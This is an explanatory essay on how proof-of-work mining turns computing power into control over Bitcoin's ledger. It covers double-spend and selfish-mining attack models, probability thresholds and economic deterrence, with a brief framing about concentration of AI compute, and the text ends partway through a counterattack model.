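# What proof-of-work mining centralization teaches about thresholds of compute concentration

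## How proof-of-work turns computing power into control

Proof-of-work lets computers with no reason to trust one another keep a single shared record without an appointed bookkeeper. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to run on it, uses the record as a ledger of payments. Participants compete to add each new page by running computations, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. Anyone who gathers more than half of that power gains some control over everyone else who uses the ledger. Bitcoin has run since 2009 and many smaller currencies have copied its design, so we now have years of public evidence of computing power concentrating and of what its holders did next.

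The record of mining centralization is relevant beyond cryptocurrency because control of AI compute, the capacity of the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, can concentrate too. In both cases, we can ask at what concentration an actor gains power over others and what stops the actor from using it. In mining, the software itself determines that level of concentration.

### The hash puzzle

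Unlike a physical coin or banknote, a digital coin can be spent twice unless something prevents it. A digital signature proves that the coin's owner agreed to hand it over, but not that the owner hadn't already signed the same coin over to somebody else. Banks deal with this by keeping the only authoritative list of who has what. *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper in which the pseudonymous Nakamoto introduced the currency, proposed doing without the bank by announcing every transaction publicly and having the participants agree on a single order of transactions.

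Participants called miners gather the announced transactions into blocks. To add a block, a miner has to solve a hash puzzle. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length that looks random, and the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. The miner joins together the hash of the previous block, the new transactions and a freely chosen number, the nonce, and looks for a nonce that makes the output small enough:

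$$H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{previous hash} \,\|\, \text{transactions}) < \text{target}$$

The only known way to find a solution is to try one nonce after another, though anyone can check a solution with a single hash. If the target covered one percent of all possible outputs, a miner would need about 100 tries, as the textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* (2016) explains. The real target is so much smaller that a block took about 10^20 tries at the end of 2014. The network's hashrate (hashes computed per second) in late November 2026 implies roughly 6 × 10^23 tries per block.

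Each try at the puzzle is an independent draw, so miners find blocks roughly in proportion to their share of the hashrate. A miner with 0.1 percent finds about one block in a thousand, and a miner with 40 percent finds about 400. Bonneau, Miller and colleagues pointed out in *SoK* (2015), a survey of Bitcoin research, that if the puzzle took a fixed amount of work, the fastest miner would finish first every time and take every block.

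Faster machines speed up blocks only temporarily. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks at ten minutes each, the software on every participant's computer recalculates the difficulty of the puzzle. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the 2,016 blocks ending on November 27, 2026 took only 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61 percent. The previous 2,016 had taken 15.4 days, and the difficulty had fallen by 9.13 percent. A miner who changed nothing on November 27 could expect 7.08 percent fewer bitcoins a day from then on, because the network had sped up. If every miner doubles its machines, nobody gets more blocks once the difficulty adjusts. Half of all hashrate is therefore a share threshold, meaning a limit on one actor's fraction of the total, and it can correspond to any number of machines.

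### Why everyone follows the chain with the most work

Each block contains the hash of the block before it. Changing an old block changes its hash, which breaks the link to the next block. A forger therefore has to solve the puzzle again for the altered block and every block after it, while the rest of the network keeps adding new ones.

Sometimes two miners solve the puzzle at nearly the same moment and the chain splits. Nodes, the computers that store the ledger and check each new block against the rules, choose the valid chain that contains the most work. If the branches are tied, miners build on whichever reached them first. The next block usually breaks the tie, and the losing block becomes an orphan block. Many descriptions call this the longest-chain rule, but *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) notes that the software counts work, not blocks. Bonneau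 and colleagues explain that if nodes chose the chain with the most blocks, an attacker could falsify the timestamps on a private branch to lower its difficulty, then add many blocks that each take little work.

The heaviest-chain rule lets a node that has been offline for a month find the accepted history without relying on a trusted party. It also gives miners a reason to stay with the majority. A miner who adds a block receives newly created bitcoins (3.125 per block in 2026) plus the fees in the block, and these have value only on the chain that other people accept.

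Under this rule, a payment is never quite final. Each further block on top of it, called a confirmation, adds to the work a forger would have to redo. Many recipients wait for six confirmations, a number Bonneau and colleagues call arbitrary. Waiting longer helps against an attacker with less than half of the hashrate, but an attacker with more than half eventually catches up, however long the recipient waits.

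### A double spend, step by step

The standard way to profit from this is to double spend against an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for dollars or other coins. Moroz and colleagues describe the steps.

1. The attacker deposits coins at the exchange, say 100 bitcoins. The deposit goes into the public chain like any other payment. In private, the attacker starts a second chain that branches off just before the deposit, and in this chain a different transaction sends the same 100 bitcoins back to an address of its own.
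2. The exchange waits for its usual number of confirmations. Both chains grow during the wait. If the attacker has 60 percent of the hashrate, it adds on average three secret blocks for every two public ones.
3. The exchange credits the deposit. The attacker sells the bitcoins for dollars and withdraws the dollars.
4. The attacker publishes the secret chain. It holds more work, so every node that follows the rule switches to it. Such a replacement of recent blocks is a reorganization. On the new chain the coins never went to the exchange, which has now lost the bitcoins as well as the dollars.

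The attacker has forged no signature, and every node has followed its software correctly. The third step is the difficult one. Coin Center, a research and advocacy group on cryptocurrency policy, observes that the attacker must keep its majority until it has withdrawn the cash from the bank, because otherwise the bank can freeze the money once the attack is discovered. An attacker that withdraws a different cryptocurrency avoids the bank, so this protection depends on what the exchange pays out.

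### What a majority can do, and what it cannot

Bonneau and colleagues describe two uses of a majority besides reversing the miner's own recent payments. The majority miner can keep chosen transactions out of the ledger by leaving them out of its own blocks and refusing to build on rival blocks that include them. It can also ignore all rival blocks. Because its own chain will outgrow theirs, every block they find will end up an orphan, and the majority miner will collect all the rewards.

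A majority miner may find milder versions of these attacks more tempting. *How a Mining Monopoly Can Attack Bitcoin* (2014), a Hacking Distributed post by the computer scientists Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, appeared days after a single mining pool, GHash.IO, had passed half of Bitcoin's hashrate. Eyal and Sirer objected to the phrase "the 51% attack" because it suggests one blunt act. A majority miner could discard only a few percent of a competitor's blocks and blame slow connections. It could also demand a high fee from one wealthy holder while still processing small payments for pennies, and it could do this without rejecting other miners' blocks. If a miner with 80 percent of the hashrate left certain transactions out of its own blocks, their average wait for a first confirmation would rise from 10 minutes to 50, because other miners would produce only one block in five.

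Outright censorship, at least, is hard to hide. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* notes that transactions travel between nodes before any miner includes them, so everybody can see when a valid payment goes unconfirmed for a long time.

Nodes limit what an attacker with most of the computing power can do. Every node checks every block and discards any that breaks the rules, no matter how much work went into it. As Nakamoto wrote in 2008, an attacker who outpaces everyone else still cannot create value out of nothing or take money that never belonged to the attacker. Spending someone else's coins requires that person's signature, which hashing cannot produce. An attacker can keep extending a chain that awards it 100 bitcoins per block, but a merchant who runs a node will never accept those coins as payment.

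Nakamoto also noted that this protection does not cover lightweight wallets, which check the work behind a chain but not whether its transactions follow the rules. An attacker with a majority of the computing power can make these wallets accept fabricated transactions for as long as the majority lasts. Nakamoto expected businesses that receive frequent payments to run their own nodes.

### Can a majority dictate the rules?

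Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that lists like these understated the danger. In *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014), published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy the same week as Eyal and Sirer's post, he wrote that a majority miner could in effect change Bitcoin's rules at any time. His two examples were a rule that everyone pays the miner 5 percent of each transaction and a rule that creates a million new bitcoins for the miner.

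Readers quickly objected, including a commenter named Martin Wolf, who argued that nodes would reject the million new coins even if they came from a miner with 100 percent of the hashrate. Felten replied that saying the protocol forbids something proves little, because mining would be unnecessary if people could be relied on to follow the protocol against their own interest. A majority miner can punish those who refuse a new rule by excluding their transactions or orphaning their blocks until accepting the rule serves them better than resisting it.

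The fullest answer to the claim that miners make the rules came later, in Hacking Distributed's *Time for Bitcoin Users to Reclaim Their Voice* (2016). It replied to the head of the exchange Coinbase, who had written that whatever a majority of miners vote for is by definition the new Bitcoin. The post argued that miners need ordinary money to pay their bills, and they get it from exchanges and users. If exchanges and users refuse the new coins, miners can't pay those bills, however long their chain is. In an extreme case, users could change the puzzle itself, making existing mining machines useless. Felten had already answered a similar suggestion in 2014, saying that such a switch would be costly and that the community might not agree on a new puzzle quickly. The 2016 post conceded part of this, acknowledging that users who break away and keep the old puzzle are exposed to attack by the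 miners they left behind.

Felten's two examples differ in whether the majority needs anyone else's consent, though neither side put it this way. The 5 percent fee adds a restriction. Blocks that contain only paying transactions are valid under the existing rules, so nodes accept them, and a majority can impose the fee by orphaning all other blocks. The million coins would require nodes to accept something they now reject, so the miner would need the agreement of the people who run the nodes. A majority can therefore tighten the rules by itself but not loosen them. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies*, which Felten later co-wrote, fits this narrower reading, since it states that a 51 percent attacker cannot raise the block reward.

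Only the original argument's point about bargaining still holds. Bitcoin has no formal procedure for changing its rules. In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* (2013), Kroll, Davey and Felten expected it to be governed like an open-source project, where leaders who act against the will of the community lose their legitimacy. A year later, Felten worried that the community would find it much harder to agree when one party could wreck the system, even if that party never did so and even if the threat might not work.

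### Four layers of control

Several different parties are involved in producing each hash, so "the majority miner" described so far need not be a single actor. Any of these parties can become dominant while the others stay dispersed.

Chip makers are at the start of the supply chain. Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips built for a single task, which here compute one hash function and are nearly useless for anything else. An ASIC maker decides who gets the newest machines, when, and at what price. Hacking Distributed estimated in 2016 that mining hardware went out of date every 18 months, so owners had to keep buying new machines from the makers.

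Machine owners buy the chips, pay for the electricity and can switch the machines off. In principle anyone can mine, but the cost of equipment has pushed mining toward large owners.

Most owners of mining hardware do not choose the contents of blocks. A miner with 0.1 percent of the hashrate finds a block about once a week on average but can go weeks without one, so many owners join a mining pool to even out their income. The pool operator sends members a block template, which is a draft block with the transactions already chosen. Members send back near-solutions as evidence of their work, and the operator divides the rewards and keeps a small fee. According to Bonneau and colleagues, pools have organized the majority of mining power since 2013. The operator therefore directs hashrate that it does not own. Felten described the operator as a coalition leader, whose power lasts only while the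 members stay, but added that an operator who abused a majority could use some of the gains to pay members bonuses for staying. Someone who owns a majority of the hashrate does not need to retain members.

The state where the machines are located can command all the other parties involved in mining within its borders. It can do this without any hashrate of its own, as long as it can find large buildings that use a lot of power. John D. Cook's *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) plots the network's hashrate over time and shows a visible dip in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining.

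## What probability models say about the share needed to attack

An attacker with more than half of a network's hashrate eventually overtakes the other miners, but an attacker with less than half can still succeed by luck. Nakamoto calculated the odds in the 2008 paper, and they depend on the attacker's share and on how many confirmations the victim waits for. Later researchers corrected the calculation and also analyzed selfish mining, a different attack that can be profitable with a third of the hashrate or less and doesn't require defrauding a merchant.

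### Catching up from behind

Nakamoto compared the race between the public chain and a secret one to gambler's ruin, a problem about a gambler who bets one dollar at a time. *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks* (Ozisik and Levine, 2017) traces the problem to Pascal and Fermat in 1656. In Nakamoto's version, the gambler starts in debt, has unlimited credit and wants to break even. The debt is the number of blocks the secret chain is behind the public one.

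Write $q$ for the attacker's share of the hashrate and $p = 1 - q$ for the share of the other miners, whom this literature calls honest. Each new block shrinks the debt by one with probability $q$ and adds one to it with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the chance that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. Either it finds the next block and draws level, or the honest miners find it and the attacker has two blocks to make up, one after the other. So

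$$a = q + p\,a^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and $q/p$. If $q$ is below one half, the attacker loses ground on average and the right answer is $q/p$. Making up $z$ blocks means making up one block $z$ times, a step that Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double spend races*, use for a short proof of Nakamoto's first result:

$$\text{chance of ever catching up from } z \text{ blocks behind} = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{z}$$

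An attacker whose share of the hashrate, $q$, is one half or more will eventually catch up with probability 1, however far behind it is. An attacker with 10 percent of the hashrate that is six blocks behind has about one chance in 531,000 of catching up. With 30 percent its chance is 0.6 percent, and with 40 percent it is 8.8 percent.

### What happens while the victim waits

The attacker's chances are better than those odds suggest, because the attacker mines in secret while the recipient waits for confirmations. In the time the honest miners take to find $z$ blocks, the attacker finds $\lambda = zq/p$ on average. An attacker with 40 percent of the hashrate therefore finds an average of four blocks during six confirmations, and typically has only two blocks to make up rather than six.

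The actual number varies around this average. Nakamoto assumed that it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how many independent events happen in a fixed period. For each possible number $k$ of secret blocks, Nakamoto multiplied its probability by the chance of making up the remaining $z - k$, and added up the results:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{z-1} \frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\left[1 - (q/p)^{z-k}\right]$$

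Ozisik and Levine work through a case in which an attacker has a quarter of the hashrate and the merchant waits for three confirmations, so the attacker finds an average of $\lambda = 1$ block during the wait. The attacker has an 18 percent chance of finding exactly two blocks in that time, and then a one-in-three chance of making up the one block it still trails by. This outcome therefore adds about 6 percentage points to the attack's total chance of success.

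The trouble with the Poisson distribution is that the wait has no fixed length. It ends when the honest miners have found $z$ blocks, and if they are slow, the attacker gets extra time. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, used the negative binomial distribution instead, which counts how many blocks the attacker finds before the honest miners find their $z$th. The formula becomes

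$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{z-1} \binom{k+z-1}{k}\left(p^z q^k - p^k q^z\right)$$

The table shows the chance that a double spend ever succeeds under each formula.

| Confirmations | 10% share, Nakamoto | 10% share, Rosenfeld | 30% share, Nakamoto | 30% share, Rosenfeld | 40% share, Nakamoto | 40% share, Rosenfeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
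| 6 | 0.024% | 0.059% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |

In a reply to Carvalho's *Mining Hashrate Caps* (2014) on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Mark Friedenbach posted success rates for an attacker with a 40 percent share, which Nakamoto's paper does not give. He was criticizing the pool GHash.IO's pledge to stay just under that share, because the pool would still have a 50 percent chance of reversing a payment with six confirmations.

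Rosenfeld's correction matters most for small attackers. At six confirmations, it more than doubles the estimated risk from an attacker with 10 percent of the hash rate. For an attacker with 40 percent, it lowers the estimate slightly at six confirmations and raises it only from eight onward. Both Nakamoto's and Rosenfeld's formulas also give the attacker a small head start. Ozisik and Levine say Nakamoto erred by computing the chance of drawing level, because the attacker has to get one block ahead. Rosenfeld gets the same exponents by assuming that the attacker had one block ready before the attack began.

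### How long is long enough

Nakamoto calculated that a recipient who wants to keep the risk of a reversed payment below 0.1 percent needs 5 confirmations against an attacker with 10 percent of the hashrate, 24 against 30 percent and 89 against 40 percent. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco corrected these numbers to 6, 32 and 133, and their number for an attacker with 45 percent is 539. If the attacker moves its machines from the public chain to a secret one, public blocks also arrive more slowly. With 40 percent of the hashrate gone, 133 blocks take about 37 hours, and with 45 percent gone, 539 blocks take almost a week.

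Rosenfeld traces the customary six confirmations to two assumptions: that no attacker will gather more than 10 percent of the hashrate, and that a risk below 0.1 percent is negligible. Rosenfeld also points out that protection depends only on the number of blocks, so a currency with faster blocks gives its users the same protection in less time, as long as the attacker can keep its machines running.

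Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that for long waits, each further confirmation multiplies the risk of a successful attack by roughly $4pq$, where $q$ is the attacker's share of the mining power and $p$ is everyone else's. For an attacker with 10 percent, this factor is 0.36, so each block removes almost two thirds of the remaining risk. The factor rises to 0.84 at 30 percent, 0.96 at 40 percent and 0.99 at 45 percent. At 50 percent it reaches 1, and waiting longer no longer reduces the risk.

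A recipient can also take into account how long the confirmations took. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco give a version of the formula that does this, and Bitcoin Optech offers an online calculator based on it. If six confirmations arrive at the average pace, an attacker with 10 percent of the hash rate has a 0.024 percent chance of success. If they take twice as long, the chance rises to about 0.42 percent.

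### The price of not giving up

Nakamoto's attacker never gives up, however far behind it falls. Ozisik and Levine find this a strange opponent, since it has unlimited money to run its machines but none to buy more of them. The assumption makes little difference to the attacker's odds. In their calculations, an attacker with a share below about 45 percent does nearly as well if it gives up after falling about 35 blocks further behind. The assumption matters much more for the attacker's finances, because every block on a failed secret chain is a reward it could have collected by mining honestly. *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) calls Nakamoto's strategy unsound because an attacker that keeps mining from far behind risks total ruin.

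If the attacker has to make a profit, the number of confirmations needed depends on the size of the payment. Rosenfeld assumed an attacker who cheats five merchants at once and gives up after finding 20 blocks, at a time when each block paid 25 bitcoins. Under these assumptions, six confirmations make it unprofitable for an attacker with 10 percent of the hashrate to target payments of up to about 168,000 bitcoins. The limit falls to 539 bitcoins at 30 percent of the hashrate and 102 at 40 percent. Rosenfeld warns against taking these figures too literally. *On Profitability of Nakamoto double spend* (2019) also gives the attacker a stopping rule, and finds that one or two confirmations are enough for average payments if the attacker has a small share of the hashrate.

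However, the odds that a single attempt succeeds may be the wrong thing to measure. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, observe that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, however low those odds are. Only the cost of failed attempts then protects recipients, and selfish mining can reduce that cost to zero.

### Selfish mining, state by state

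*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a large enough pool can earn more by keeping its new blocks secret for a while than by publishing them at once, even though a block earns nothing until others build on it. Honest miners don't know about the secret blocks, so they spend effort on blocks that will end up as orphans. The pool wastes some of its work too, but a smaller proportion than the honest miners do.

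What the pool does depends on its lead, meaning how many blocks its secret branch is ahead of the public chain.

- With no lead, everyone works on the same block. If the honest miners find the next one, the pool accepts it and starts again from there. If the pool finds it, the pool keeps it secret and has a lead of one.
- With a lead of one, the pool hopes to find another block and extend its lead to two. If the honest miners find one first, the pool immediately publishes its own, and the network has two branches of equal length.
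- In a tie, the pool works on its own branch and the honest miners split, each following whichever block arrived first. If the pool finds the next block, it collects two rewards. If an honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block, each side collects one. If an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, the pool gets nothing and the honest miners get two.
- With a lead of two, the pool publishes everything as soon as the honest miners find a block. Its branch is one block longer, so everyone switches to it. The pool collects two rewards and the honest block becomes an orphan.
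- With a lead of three or more, the pool publishes one block for every block the honest miners find. Since the pool is a minority, its lead eventually shrinks to two, and the next honest block ends the round.

The pool takes a risk only when it holds exactly one secret block. The size of that risk depends on $\gamma$, the fraction of honest miners who build on the pool's block in a tie.

None of this makes the pool find blocks any faster. Its extra income comes from the difficulty adjustment. With so many orphans, the accepted chain grows more slowly, so the software makes the puzzle easier, and from then on the pool's larger fraction of accepted blocks means more coins per day. Eyal and Sirer calculated this fraction by working out how often the pool is in each state and what it earns there. For a pool with a share $\alpha$ of the hashrate, up to one half, it is

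$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\left(4\alpha + \gamma(1-2\alpha)\right) - \alpha^3}{1 - \alpha\left(1 + (2-\alpha)\alpha\right)}$$

A pool with 30 percent of the hashrate would earn 30 percent of the blocks by mining honestly. With selfish mining, it earns 27.3 percent if no honest miners build on its block in a tie, 32.7 percent if half of them do, and 38.1 percent if all of them do.

Selfish mining pays when $R$ is larger than $\alpha$, which simplifies to

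$$\alpha > \frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}$$

The threshold is one third when $\gamma = 0$ and one quarter when $\gamma = 1/2$. When $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is zero, so a pool of any size gains.

Eyal and Sirer believed that a pool could push $\gamma$ close to 1 in the Bitcoin network of 2013. It could scatter many non-mining nodes across the network to listen for rival blocks and pass on the pool's block instead. Eyal and Sirer proposed that a miner who sees two branches of equal length should choose between them at random, which would fix $\gamma$ at one half and the threshold at one quarter. But some pools already had more than a quarter of the hashrate, and at times more than a third.

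### Better strategies and slower networks

Eyal and Sirer had shown that one strategy is profitable, but not whether another might do better. Sapirshtein and colleagues modeled the attack as a decision repeated after every new block. The attacker can accept the public chain, publish a longer branch, publish an equally long one to force a tie, or wait. They then computed strategies that are extremely close to optimal.

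Eyal and Sirer's pool gives up its private branch whenever it falls behind, but the best strategy sometimes keeps mining on it. An attacker with 35 percent of the hashrate that never wins a tie should continue when it has one block to the honest miners' two, and give up at one to three. Continuing adds little income. With one third of the hashrate and no help in ties, the best strategy earns 33.7 percent of blocks, compared with 33.3 percent for Eyal and Sirer's. With 47.5 percent of the hashrate, it earns 80.2 percent instead of 78.3. An attacker with a share $\alpha$ of the hashrate can earn at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of blocks, because each of its blocks can displace at most one honest block.

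The thresholds also fall a little. Under Eyal and Sirer's proposed fix, in which miners choose randomly between tied branches, an attacker needs only 23.2 percent of the hashrate, because it can force a tie even if it had no block ready when the honest one appeared. The fix weakens well-connected attackers but helps poorly connected ones.

The results so far assume that blocks reach the whole network instantly. When Sapirshtein and colleagues allowed for delays, the threshold fell to zero. Delays sometimes split the chain by accident, and the two branches can grow side by side for several blocks. A miner whose long branch has just fallen one block behind would lose the whole branch by following the rules and switching to the longer one. It does better to keep extending its own branch, however small its share of the network. Such long accidental splits are rare, and the proof doesn't estimate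 how much a small miner would gain. A threshold of zero means that some deviation from the rules is profitable for a miner of any size, which is a much weaker claim than that small miners threaten the network.

Combining selfish mining with double-spending increases the risk to recipients of payments. A selfish miner can put a conflicting payment to itself in every secret branch. If selfish mining pays at least as well as honest mining, each attempt costs the miner nothing, and one will eventually succeed. *When Should Selfish Miners Double-Spend?* (2025) calculates which numbers of confirmations are exposed to these free attempts for each combination of hashrate and $\gamma$.

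### Would a selfish pool grow into a majority?

Above the threshold, each member of a selfish pool earns more as the pool grows. Eyal and Sirer concluded that profit-seeking miners would join and existing members would welcome them until the pool had a majority. If so, a pool with a quarter or a third of the hashrate is dangerous mainly because it would grow to a majority.

*Theoretical Bitcoin Attacks with less than Half of the Computational Power* (Bahack, 2013) independently derived the same profit condition and credited the basic idea of the attack to a 2010 forum thread. But Bahack thought an open pool couldn't carry out the attack, because it would have to share its secret blocks with anonymous members. In Bahack's view, only a very large solo miner or a small, well-organized group could keep the blocks secret. Eyal and Sirer's partial answer was that a pool manager can show different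 blocks to different members and expel anyone who leaks them.

Bahack expected some honest miners to switch off as selfish mining cut their income. The puzzle would then get easier until mining paid the rest as well as before. If an attacker with a quarter of the hashrate wins every tie, honest miners with another quarter of the original hashrate leave. The attacker then has a third of the remaining hashrate and mines half of all accepted blocks. If the attacker starts with more than a quarter, honest miners keep leaving until none remain, so Bahack put Bitcoin's theoretical limit at a bit less than a quarter.

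In 2013, Bahack doubted that real miners would leave so readily, because they would struggle to resell their ASICs, and judged the attack unrealistic. Little evidence has appeared since, but *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) found that a live campaign with an average share of about 23 percent earned no more than honest mining would have.

### A danger line that moves

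In these models, the danger begins below one half of the hashrate. In Rosenfeld's figures for six confirmations, the chance of a successful double spend is 2.3 percent for an attacker with 20 percent of the hashrate, 49 percent at 40 and 89 percent at 48. The chance doesn't jump sharply between 48 and 50, but at one half the victim can no longer reduce the risk by waiting for more confirmations.

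When an attacker has less than half the hashrate, the danger depends largely on how many confirmations the victim waits for. Someone who tolerates a 1 percent risk is safe from attackers with up to about 4 percent of the hashrate after two confirmations, about 16 percent after six, and about 22 percent after ten. The limit approaches one half as the number of confirmations increases. For selfish mining, the limit depends on how quickly blocks travel and whose block arrives first, which an outsider cannot determine from pool shares.

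An attacker with more than half of the mining power is certain to catch up eventually, but it can take a long time. With 51 percent, it gains an average of two blocks on its rivals for every hundred the two sides find together. If it starts six blocks behind, it needs about 300 blocks to draw level, or roughly two days. Rosenfeld notes that a majority does not guarantee success if the attacker cannot keep its machines running that long.

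All of these results also take the attacker's share as given. In practice the recipient doesn't know it, and as Ozisik and Levine point out, a miner nobody has heard of can bring new machines to an attack. The double-spend formulas also assume constant difficulty. Bahack showed that an attacker of any size could eventually rewrite any block by manipulating the difficulty, but the typical wait is too long for the result to matter in practice.

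The models also leave out the market. They measure the attacker's income in blocks or coins, which assumes that a coin is worth the same after a visible attack as before it. They also leave out any response from the people under attack. The merchant hands over the goods after the agreed number of confirmations, even if many orphan blocks have appeared that day, and honest miners keep following the standard rules while the attacker takes their rewards. A falling price or an exchange that suspends withdrawals could make the attacker lose money even after winning the race.

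## What economic models say about deterrence

Economists compare the cost of obtaining a majority of the hashrate with what an attack would bring in. Nakamoto expected a miner with a majority to earn more by following the rules than by undermining the currency it earns. Later models show that which choice earns more depends on whether the attacker owns its machines and on what happens to the coin's price after the attack.

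### Three equations

The best-known model is in *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024). Budish first circulated the argument in 2018, and its core is three equations.

The first equation determines how many machines mine. Let $N$ be the network's hashrate and $c$ the cost of running one unit of hashrate for the ten minutes an average block takes, including electricity and a rental charge for the machine. Let $p$ now stand for the payment a miner receives per block, in new coins and fees. If $p$ is larger than $Nc$, newcomers switch on more machines to share the same payments, until the profit is gone:

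$$Nc = p$$

Budish estimates that miners have been paid an average of about $250,000 per block in recent years. Miners as a group therefore spend about that much every ten minutes, or $36 million a day.

The second equation says that an attack must not pay. An attacker from outside brings $A$ times the honest miners' hashrate, with $A$ greater than 1, and runs it for $t$ block-lengths of ten minutes. If a successful attack is worth $V$, it loses money when

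$$A\,N c\,t > V$$

Since $Nc$ equals $p$, the two conditions combine into a third:

$$p > \frac{V}{A\,t}$$

The payment for every single block has to be large compared with what an attacker could gain from one attack.

The cost of an attack depends on how long it takes. In Budish's base case, the attacker spends its coins over an hour's worth of blocks and the recipients wait another hour. The cheapest attack then uses 59 percent of all hashrate, lasts 14 block-lengths on average, and costs as much as the honest miners spend on 20 blocks. An attacker with only 51 percent takes so long to pull ahead that it pays about three times as much. At $250,000 per block, the cheapest attack costs $5 million, so the payments to miners deter only attacks worth less than that. If the spending and waiting together last a week, the cheapest attack costs about $275 million.

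The cost of this protection rises in proportion to the size of the theft it must deter. In the base case, deterring a $1 billion attack would require paying miners $2.6 trillion a year, and deterring a $40 billion attack would require the world's entire economic output of 2023. Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank with no police to call and no court to punish robbers later. It relies entirely on guards, who protect only that bank, while a court can deter robberies at thousands of banks at once.

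Budish thinks Nakamoto made a mistake by defining security as a threshold share of computing power. A company that runs its own servers can sensibly ask what fraction of them might fail at once. But on a network that anyone can join, an attacker can buy or rent enough computing power to exceed any threshold, so the network's security depends on how much that would cost.

### Flow and stock

Five million dollars is little compared with the largest Bitcoin transactions, some of which exceeded $1 billion in 2019, according to Moroz and colleagues. Yet nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin. Budish's explanation is that the $5 million covers only the flow cost, the cost of running machines during the attack. An attacker that owns its machines may also face a stock cost, the value those machines lose because of the attack.

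To estimate the stock cost, Budish splits the running cost $c$ into a charge for the machine and a charge for electricity. If a unit of hashrate costs $C$ to buy and its owner needs a return of $r$ per block-length to cover interest and wear, the machine charge is $rC$. Let $\mu$ be the machines' share of total mining costs. The value of all the machines in the network is then

$$NC = \frac{\mu\,p}{r}$$

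Budish assumes that machines make up 40 percent of costs and that owners need a return of 50 percent a year, or about 0.0008 percent per ten minutes, because ASICs go out of date quickly and mining is risky. At $250,000 per block, the machines are worth $12.5 billion. As a check, the 2.3 million new machines that would have matched Bitcoin's hashrate in August 2023 cost about $11.5 billion at retail prices.

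An outside attacker whose machines became worthless would lose about 2,500 times the flow cost. Budish puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude, enough to explain why the largest currencies have been safe so far. A miner that already owns half the network's machines would lose half as much.

Mining machines can become worthless before the coin's price reaches zero. A miner's electricity bill stays the same when the coin loses value, so the whole loss of income comes out of what the machine earns after electricity. If machines are 40 percent of costs, a permanent 10 percent fall in the coin's price reduces their value by a quarter, and a permanent 40 percent fall eliminates it.

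This deterrent works only if the machines are useless for anything else and the attack lowers the coin's price. An owner of AI chips could sell them to other buyers and so would lose much less. The evidence that attacks lower the price is mixed. Moroz and colleagues compared three attacks on smaller currencies and found that the price fell after one, held steady after another and rose after the third.

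### What a renter pays

An attacker who rents machines has no hardware of its own to lose. It also recovers most of the rental cost, because it collects the payments for every block on its secret chain once that chain replaces the public one. Moroz and colleagues analyzed what could still deter such an attacker.

Suppose the victim waits for $e$ blocks before handing over the goods, and the attacker rents $\beta$ times the honest hashrate. Renting on that scale pushes up the rental price by a fraction $\kappa$, so the attacker pays $(1+\kappa)\beta Nc$ per block-length. Its machines find $e$ blocks in $e/\beta$ block-lengths. When we multiply the two, $\beta$ cancels out, because a larger attack is proportionally shorter. Since $Nc = p$, the rent comes to

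$$(1+\kappa)\,e\,p$$

The attacker earns $e$ block payments, but news of the attack lowers the coin's price by a fraction $\Delta$, so they are worth $(1-\Delta)\,e\,p$. The net cost is the difference:

$$(1+\kappa)\,e\,p - (1-\Delta)\,e\,p = (\kappa + \Delta)\,e\,p$$

For example, suppose renting raises the price of hashrate by 10 percent, the coin falls by 5 percent, and the wait is six blocks worth $250,000 each. The attacker pays $1.65 million in rent and earns $1.425 million from its blocks. The attack costs $225,000, so reversing any larger payment is profitable. If both prices stayed the same, the attack would cost nothing, and longer waits or higher payments to miners would not deter it.

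The formula leaves out luck and counts the stolen payment at its full value. Budish also subtracts the loss on the coins the attacker gets back, which for a $1 million payment would add another $50,000 to the cost here.

By Budish's figures, the same 5 percent fall, if permanent, would cut the value of an owner's machines by an eighth. An attacker that owned as much hashrate as the rest of the network combined would then lose about $1.6 billion, roughly 7,000 times what the renter pays.

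Bitcoin's exposure to renters therefore depends on how much hashrate is for rent. In February 2020, according to Moroz and colleagues, the rental marketplace NiceHash offered hashrate equal to about 0.5 percent of Bitcoin's. For the small currency Expanse, it regularly offered 70 times the hashrate of the whole network. A 10 percent increase in the rental price is a plausible guess for a currency like Expanse, but at that time nobody could have rented a majority of Bitcoin's hashrate on NiceHash at any price. ASIC owners also have a reason to refuse renters they suspect of planning an attack, because the owners would bear the loss in the machines' value.

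### When the victim can strike back

The victim of a double spend can recover its coins by renting enough hashrate to extend the original chain until it is ahead again, at which point the network switches back to it. Moroz and colleagues studied what happens when both the attacker and the victim know this.

Their model is a version of the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 to describe two animals fighting over food. The attacker moves first, and the two sides then take turns to fight or quit. Each attack or counterattack costs the side that launches it the same amount and lowers the value of the disputed coins, because the fighting damages the currency. An exchange that quits also loses reputation, which an anonymous attacker does not.

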